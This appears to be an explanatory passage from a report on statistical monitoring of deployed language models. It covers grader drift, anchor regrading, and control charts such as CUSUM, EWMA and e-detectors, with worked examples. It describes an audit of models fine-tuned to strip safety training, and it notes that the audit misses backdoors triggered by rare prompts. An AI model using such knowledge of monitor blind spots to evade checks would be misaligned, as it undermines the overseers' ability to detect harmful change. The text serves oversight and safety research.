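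A grader may not apply the policy it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety graders mostly relied on their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when instructed to use another. Graders may respond to strict or lenient wording without adopting a different definition of harm. An operator who edits the policy therefore can't predict how the graded rate will change, and should treat the edited grader as a new one.

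### Regrading stored responses

The most direct check on a grader is to have it label old responses again. Because the responses are fixed, changes in the model or its users cannot change the labels. Suppose an operator regrades 1,000 stored answers and 30 labels change. If the grader is the same as before, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. If 23 or more of the 30 go from harmless to harmful, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0026 or less, which is strong evidence that the grader has become stricter. A grader can also become less consistent without becoming stricter or more lenient. To check for this, the operator should compare the number of changed labels with the number that change when one version grades the answers twice.

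Li automates this check with a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, that the current grader rescores throughout monitoring. In the main setup there were 200 anchors, and the grader rescored one for every five new items. When Li replaced the grader with another version, rescoring the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The method never attributed the change to the monitored system, partly because the new version was more lenient and the main monitor tested only for falls in quality.

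A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it made the system appear to get worse. Li's method attributes an alarm to the grader if the anchors raise their own alarm before the main one or within a set window of items after it. With a window of 300 items, the attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. The method can misattribute an alarm if the anchors reveal a change too slowly. In a simulated grader change on assistant answers, with only 50 anchors, one rescoring for every 20 items and a window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

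An operator who has to replace the grader can relabel the whole baseline with the new version, so that the same grader labels both the baseline and each new day compared with it. Relabelling requires the baseline responses themselves, so they are worth storing along with their counts.

Regrading old responses can't reveal errors that occur only on new ones. If the model starts answering in a style the grader handles poorly, or users raise subjects the anchors don't cover, the grades on old responses may stay the same while those on new responses become less accurate. People therefore also need to label some recent responses, including some the grader passed, because checking only flagged responses would never reveal the harmful ones it missed. Rao and colleagues report that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. Labeling even a small random sample each month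 would give the operator a separate estimate of the grader's error rates.

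## Detecting real drift, and charts that accumulate evidence

A chart can meet the stronger bound on the average run length (ARL) without using any data from the model. Suppose an operator draws a random number between 0 and 1 every morning and raises an alarm if it is at or below 0.01. The number is a valid p-value whatever happened before, so the ARL is exactly 100 days. If the model then develops a fault, the next alarm still takes 100 days on average, because the alarms don't depend on the model.

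A chart's power to detect drift is the probability that it raises an alarm in one period after a given change. The ARL bounds put no lower limit on this power, so the operator has to calculate it separately for each change that matters.

### How long a lasting change goes unnoticed

Suppose that the change is permanent, the days are independent and the power is π on every day after the change. The delay then follows a geometric distribution, as the in-control run length does when days are independent, so

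mean delay = 1/π.

In the running example, where 12 harmful answers out of 500 raise an alarm, the binomial distribution gives:

| New harm rate | Power | Mean delay | Extra harmful answers up to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7.8% | 12.9 days | 32 |
| 2% | 30.2% | 3.3 days | 17 |
| 3% | 81.9% | 1.2 days | 12 |

The last column is the mean delay multiplied by the daily excess over the normal five. A small rise produces a larger total excess before the alarm than a large one because it takes much longer to detect. The delay also varies as widely as the run length does. After a rise to 1.5%, there is a 9% chance that 30 days pass without an alarm.

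A chart's false-alarm rate and its power rise and fall together when the baseline is an estimate. With 36 harmful answers in a baseline of 5,000, Fisher's test raises the alarm at 10 harmful answers, and a doubled harm rate takes 1.8 days to detect. With 60 in the baseline, it raises the alarm at 14, and the same change takes 7.5 days to detect. An operator with the second baseline sees very few false alarms and may wrongly conclude that the chart is working well.

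Drift is much harder to detect when the harm is rare. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is normally harmful and the operator grades 1,000 a day. At α = 0.01, two harmful answers in a day raise an alarm, and the ARL is about 214 days. If the harm rate triples, the daily power is only 3.7% and the mean delay is 27 days. In that time the operator finds about eight harmful answers instead of the normal three, but most come on separate days, and one in a day is too few to raise an alarm.

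Grading 10,000 answers a day, with an alarm at five harmful answers, reduces the mean delay to about 5.4 days. If that is too expensive, the operator can pool the existing 1,000 a day into weekly batches and raise an alarm at three harmful answers. The ARL is then 29 weeks, close to the daily chart's 214 days, and a tripled rate takes about 20 days to detect instead of 27.

### Where the Shewhart rule does best

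No chart with the same limit on false alarms is more likely than the Shewhart rule to detect a change on its first day. Suppose that days are independent and that a chart's chance of a false alarm is at most α after every possible history. Given the history, the chart's decision about today is a test of today's data at level α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful such test rejects when today's data are sufficiently more likely under the change than under normal behaviour. For a count of harmful answers, this means rejecting when the count is high enough, whatever the size of the rise. An alarm at 12 therefore has the highest possible power on the first day among charts whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 0.52%.

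Ignoring earlier periods helps most when a change is large, because one day of data is then usually enough to detect it. If a bad update raised the harm rate in the running example to 5%, the chart would almost always raise an alarm that day. A chart that also weighs earlier, normal days may need a higher count that day to raise an alarm. But when a change is too small to show up in one day, a rule that ignores earlier periods discards most of the evidence.

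### CUSUM and EWMA charts

Page's chart, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each day exceeds a reference value. A simple version for the running example is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 7), with an alarm when Cₜ is at least 6,

where Xₜ is the day's number of harmful answers. The reference value of 7 lies between the normal average of 5 and the average of 10 after a doubling. On a normal day the total usually falls, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet spell from building up credit that would hide a later change. Four days with 8, 9, 9 and 8 harmful answers take the total to 1, 3, 5 and 6, which raises an alarm. None of those days would raise one on the Shewhart chart.

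Before an alarm the total can only be a whole number from 0 to 5, so the average time to an alarm follows from six linear equations. For independent days, with the total starting at zero, they give:

| Harm rate | Shewhart, alarm at 12 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (in control) | 192 days | 190 days |
| 1.5% | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The CUSUM has almost the same ARL and nearly halves the delay in detecting a rise to 1.5%. It is slightly slower to detect a tripled rate, because a single day must have 13 harmful answers to raise an alarm on its own.

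Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, set out in what sense the CUSUM is optimal. Let Λₜ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the day's data are after the change than before it. The general CUSUM is

Vₜ = max(1, Vₜ₋₁) · Λₜ,

with an alarm when Vₜ reaches a limit. Among all charts with at least the same ARL, it has the shortest average delay for the worst possible change date and the least helpful data before the change. A close relative, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, replaces max(1, Vₜ₋₁) with 1 + Vₜ₋₁. It has the shortest average delay for a change in the distant future, after many false alarms that each restarted the chart. When Moustakides and colleagues compared the two on shifts in a normal mean, the difference was significant only for small shifts.

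Both results require independent observations and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change, but an operator rarely knows how much worse a faulty model will be. The ARL of 190 days also depends on the binomial model, with responses and days both independent. A harmless spell of three or four mildly bad days can push the CUSUM over its limit, though it would not trigger the Shewhart chart.

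Roberts's chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), smooths the data instead of adding them up:

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A small λ gives more weight to the past. With λ = 0.2 and independent days, the standard deviation of Z settles at a third of that of a single day's count. A rise from 1% to 1.5% is only 1.1 standard deviations of a daily count in the running example, but it eventually moves the average by 3.4 of its own. The alarm limits usually come from simulation, so the EWMA has the same weakness as the CUSUM when the real process differs from the simulated one.

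### A threshold sweep on a fairness monitor

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay for a CUSUM on simulated hospital data. The chart tracked a medical risk model's fairness gap, the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid. Each window covered 1,200 patients. In each of 48 runs, the chart monitored 12 windows without drift before a fault began to widen the gap.

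The sweep used three alarm limits, labelled by multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the fairness gap over eight baseline windows. Because σ is not the standard deviation of the running total, "6σ" does not imply the tiny false-alarm rate that it would on a Shewhart chart. A lag of zero means an alarm in the first affected window.

| Limit | Faults detected | Mean lag when detected | False alarms | Reported ARL |
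|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the limit cut false alarms by more than four-fifths, but it lengthened the lag and caused the chart to miss three more faults. Roy and colleagues point out that the mean lag understates how much detection worsened, because it leaves out the faults the chart never detected.

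The reported ARL is the number of drift-free windows, 576, divided by the number of false alarms. When alarms come in clusters, this differs from the average wait for the first false alarm. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from five of the 48 runs, so the average wait for a first false alarm was probably much longer than the reported ARL of 21 windows.

The errors depended heavily on the simulated population. Three random seeds each produced 16 runs. Every false alarm at 6σ came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. Roy and colleagues attribute those missed faults to that seed's noisier baseline, which raised the limit.

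The short baseline may explain the false alarms too. The chart subtracts the estimated normal gap plus an allowance of 0.005 from each window's gap and adds the result to a running total, so any error in the estimate accumulates. With a σ of about 0.05 and eight independent windows, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the total climbs by about 0.013 per window without any drift and reaches the 6σ limit in about 24 windows.

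### Averaging p-values

Nguyen and Wang propose smoothed charts whose guarantees hold under any dependence between periods. A plain EWMA of p-values lacks this property. Suppose that whenever one day's p-value is at or below 0.02, the next day's is 0.02 minus that value. Each p-value can be valid on its own, but their average is 0.01 2% of the time, twice the 1% that a valid p-value allows.

Doubling the average fixes this, and a smaller multiplier is enough when the latest day has most of the weight. Starting from A₁ = P₁, the simplest version of the chart is

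Aₜ = λPₜ + (1 − λ)Aₜ₋₁ and Qₜ = c · Aₜ,

where c is 2 or 1/λ, whichever is smaller. Each Qₜ is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the process has been in control up to period t, so the bound of (1 + 1/α)/2 applies. Other versions average the r-th powers of the p-values and then take the r-th root. A negative r gives small p-values more influence, but the multiplier is then (1 + r)^(1/r), which is 12.9 for r = −0.9.

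At the same α, these charts cannot raise an alarm before the plain p-value chart does, because an average is never below its smallest term and the multiplier is at least 1. With r = −0.9, the chart in the running example would never raise an alarm even if every day had 12 harmful answers. Each day's p-value would be 0.0052, and the combined value would settle at 12.9 times that, or 0.067.

Most of these averages lose validity given the past, even when the daily p-values have it. Nguyen and Wang prove that one family keeps it. Its simplest member is

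Qₜ = Pₜ + (1 − λ)Qₜ₋₁, starting from Q₁ = P₁/λ.

This is because Qₜ is never smaller than Pₜ. But that also means that, at the same α, the chart raises an alarm on only some of the days when the plain chart does.

The simulations applied both kinds of average to p-values from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with one stored baseline of 50 observations and batches of 40 to 60. The table gives the average number of periods until the first alarm over 100 runs.

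| What the new data look like | Plain, α = 0.01 | Plain, α = 0.05 | Average valid given the past (λ = 0.9), α = 0.05 | Average with r = −0.9 (λ = 0.5), α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,466 | 86 | 2,005 | 32,847 |
| Mean up by half a standard deviation | 36 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 85 |
| Mean up by one standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Variance doubled | 374 | 19 | 143 | 1,549 |
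| Cauchy distribution (far heavier tails) | 59 | 11 | 34 | 704 |

In control, the chart with r = −0.9 ran more than 3,000 times as long as its guaranteed 10.5 periods. But it took 26 to 80 times as long as the plain chart at the same α to detect three of the four changes. Nguyen and Wang describe the detection delays as "slightly larger" in many scenarios and consider them worthwhile for such long in-control runs. Their assessment is fair for the fourth change, a shift of one standard deviation.

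Some of the averages in the paper are also too noisy to use. At α = 0.01, the chart with λ = 0.9 took 54,842 periods on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, with a standard error of 54,472. A standard error that close to the average means that one of the 100 runs was long enough to account for almost all of the average.

The case for averaging is strongest when the charts compared have similar false-alarm rates, but charts with the same α have very different ones. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the chart with λ = 0.9 and α = 0.05 raises a false alarm on about 1% of days, like a plain chart with α = 0.01. An alarm requires a total of at most 0.05 from today's p-value, a tenth of yesterday's, a hundredth of the day before's and so on. Today's p-value must therefore be low and yesterday's fairly low, which is common during a lasting change. In the table, this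 chart detects every change sooner than the plain chart at α = 0.01, but only the differences for the shift of one standard deviation and for the Cauchy distribution exceed two standard errors.

This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. At α = 0.05, the guaranteed minimum ARL is 20 periods if the p-values are valid given the past and 10.5 if not, compared with 100 and 50.5 at α = 0.01. The 1% false-alarm rate holds only under independence.

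Nguyen and Wang also simulated changes whose size varied from period to period. In these simulations, the charts with negative r sometimes reached their fifth alarm before the plain chart, for example after 9.1 periods instead of 12.4. The earlier fifth alarm does not reflect more evidence, because one very bad day can cause all five alarms. With r = −0.9 and λ = 0.5, a single p-value of 0.00001 keeps the combined value below 0.01 for five days.

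### Multiplying evidence: test martingales

Averaging the daily evidence is valid under any dependence between days, but the average of several moderately suspicious days is still only moderately suspicious. Multiplying the evidence lets it accumulate, but requires a stronger assumption. Each day's factor Lₜ must be nonnegative, and its expected value in control must be at most 1 given everything observed before that day. Such a factor is an e-value conditional on the past.

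In the running example, each harmful answer can multiply the evidence by 2 and each harmless one by 98/99. These are the likelihood ratios for a harm rate of 2% against 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the expected factor for one answer is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 98/99 = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

A day with five harmful answers then has a factor of 0.21, and a day with ten has a factor of 7.1.

The running product Wₜ = L₁ × … × Lₜ is often compared to the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis and reinvests everything. When the expected factor is exactly 1, the product is a test martingale. Ville's inequality states that, in control,

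Pr(Wₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An alarm at W = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long monitoring lasts.

This suits a comparison that starts on a known date, such as an audit of a new version. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, learns which scores separate the two models. If the scores are b for the original and b′ for the current model, the evidence is multiplied by

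(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The tolerance ε is the largest difference in behaviour the auditor is willing to ignore. The paper measures this difference as the largest gap that any available network could produce between the two models' average outputs. If the difference is at most ε, the numerator's expected value is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the whole factor's expected value is at most 1.

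To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. They gave the models prompts designed to draw out toxic text and scored the outputs automatically for toxicity. With α = 0.05, no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per test, the audit detected a change in almost 80% of tests even for the altered Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions.

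False positives stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model. But each model had only 24 such tests, so it had at most one false positive, and one in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. Ville's inequality is a better reason to trust the 5% limit than these tests are.

In a second experiment, which used the tolerance ε, fine-tuning Llama 3 on unrelated tasks raised its toxicity, and the audit detected all five fine-tuned versions in every test when ε was small. The most toxic version, trained on code, stereotype detection and altered sentences, was more toxic than a version built to refuse less. For another version, 3 of 24 tests gave false positives at two settings of ε. A test with a true 5% error rate would produce at least that many about 12% of the time, so the result does not contradict the guarantee.

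The audit depends on a good scoring function and cannot reliably find a backdoor, which changes behaviour only on rare trigger prompts. It also compares two fixed models. Detecting a change on an unknown future date is harder, because the product shrinks while the process is in control.

In the running example, a typical normal day multiplies W by 0.21, so after 30 such days W is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. If the harm rate then doubles, a typical day multiplies W by 7.1. W takes about 24 days to get back to 1, and another day or two to reach the alarm threshold of 20. If the rate doubled after a full normal year instead, the delay would be more than nine months.

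### E-detectors

The remedy is to start a new bet every day. *E-detectors* gives each starting date its own product and adds the products together. The total follows a simple recursion,

Mₜ = Lₜ · (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0,

with an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart with the likelihood ratio replaced by any valid evidence factor. In control, the expected value of Mₜ given the past is at most Mₜ₋₁ + 1, so the total rises by at most 1 a day on average. This makes it an e-detector, and the alarm at 1/α therefore gives an ARL of at least 1/α.

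On a run of normal days with five harmful answers each, the total settles at about 0.27, so a long normal run does little to delay a later alarm. If the total starts at zero and three days in a row have ten harmful answers each, it rises to 7.1, 57 and then 411, and the chart raises an alarm on the third day at α = 0.01. The Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm on any of the three days.

This guarantee needs only the limit on the expected factor, so the days don't have to be independent. The limit holds if each answer's chance of being harmful is at most 1% regardless of earlier answers, which is the same assumption that protects a p-value chart against changing traffic. It also holds on a fixed panel whose prompts fail independently at different rates averaging 1%, because the prompts' expected factors then average 1, and positive numbers that average 1 have a product of at most 1. If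 the 1% is an estimate that is too low, the expected factor exceeds 1 every day and the guarantee fails.

The operator doesn't need to know the size of the change in advance, because an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. For example, the operator could average three e-detectors designed for harm rates of 1.5%, 2% and 3%. The average reaches 100 by the time any one of them reaches 300. If the harm rate doubles, reaching 300 instead of 100 takes about half a day longer.

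Daily p-values can also supply the evidence, if each is valid given the past. One conversion is L = 1/(2√p), whose expected value is 1 when p is uniform. It doesn't use any information about what kind of change to expect, so it detects drift more slowly. With ten harmful answers a day, the p-value is 0.031 each day, and the alarm comes on day 5 instead of day 3.

For a grader that gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* uses the factor 1 + λ(score − θ), where θ is the normal average score. To detect a rise, the operator chooses a λ between 0 and 1/θ before seeing the score. *E-detectors* applies a similar method for bounded data to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. Its chart guaranteed an ARL of at least 1,000 games, assuming only that no margin would exceed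 80 points. The chart detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

A CUSUM-style e-detector keeps the largest of the products instead of their sum, with the update Mₜ = Lₜ · max(Mₜ₋₁, 1). With an alarm at 1/α, it has the same guarantee but never alarms before the summed version does, so *E-detectors* recommends the sum when the operator cannot calculate a tighter limit.

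The guarantee also covers an earlier method from *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017), which multiplies evidence from conformal p-values. The product shrank here too, so the team reset its logarithm to zero whenever it fell below zero, and noted that this broke the theoretical validity of their test. The reset removes the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it turns the chart into a CUSUM-style e-detector, so an alarm threshold of 1/α still gives an ARL of at least 1/α if the p-values are valid given the past. On simulated shifts in a normal mean, Volkhonskiy and colleagues found delays not much longer than those of optimal charts designed with both distributions known.

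### Keeping a lifetime limit on false alarms

An operator who wants the lifetime limit can keep it and still detect late changes. Instead of staking 1 every day, the operator stakes amounts that add up to at most 1 over all time, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) on day t:

Mₜ = Lₜ · (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))).

If the process stays in control, the chance that the chart ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A later change takes longer to detect because the chart starts betting on it with a smaller stake, but *E-detectors* notes that the delay typically grows only with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs.

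In the running example with a 5% lifetime limit, a chart that accumulates evidence takes about 5 days to detect a doubling of the harm rate on day 31, and 7 to 8 days to detect one on day 365. These estimates divide the logarithm of the required growth by the average daily growth. By day 365, the chart is much faster than a Shewhart rule with a shrinking α and the same lifetime limit, which needs 20 harmful answers in one day to signal. A doubled harm rate produces that many on only 0.3% of days.

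### When normal behaviour is unknown

All of these charts need some description of normal behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, dated July 2026, presents a chart that needs neither this description nor the direction of the change. It sums the evidence against each candidate distribution for an unchanged process and uses the smallest sum, so it raises an alarm only when no single candidate can plausibly explain the whole record. The ARL is at least 1/α if the observations are independent draws from one of the candidates, and an appendix extends the method to a simple form of dependence.

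When the change comes late enough and α is small, the delay is approximately log(1/α)/I, where I measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. For a shift in the mean of data with normal-like tails, I is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. A chart designed with full knowledge of the distributions would have the same delay on normally distributed data. The change must come late because the chart uses earlier data as its baseline, so it has nothing to compare against if the model was already faulty on the first day.

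The same difficulty makes the average delay infinite under the lifetime limit. The distribution after the change is one that an unchanged process could also have, so a chart with a 5% lifetime limit must run forever without an alarm at least 95% of the time when all the data come from that distribution. The paper shows that, after any real change, the chart still has some chance of never raising an alarm. For this version, the paper gives bounds on the delay that hold with high probability instead of an average.

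These methods are recent, and none of the tests described here involved monitoring a deployed language model through a change on an unknown date. The table compares the methods' guarantees. "Valid evidence" means a daily factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 while the process is in control.

| Method | Guarantee on false alarms | What the guarantee assumes | Where it works best |
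|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart rule on p-values | ARL of at least (1 + 1/α)/2, or 1/α | Valid p-values; for 1/α, valid given the past | Large, sudden changes |
| CUSUM or EWMA with calculated limits | The calculated ARL | A correct model of normal behaviour, including dependence | Small, lasting changes of a predictable size |
| Averaged p-values | ARL of at least (1 + 1/α)/2, or 1/α for one family | Valid p-values; for 1/α, valid given the past | Lasting changes, if the operator accepts a higher α |
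| Test martingale | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α | Valid evidence | Audits that start on a known date |
| E-detector | ARL of at least 1/α | Valid evidence | Small, lasting changes on an unknown date |
| E-detector with shrinking stakes | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α | Valid evidence | Lasting changes when any false alarm is very costly |
| Non-partitioned e-detector | Either of the e-detector guarantees | In the main version, independent draws from one unknown distribution | Changes after a long stable period with no separate baseline |
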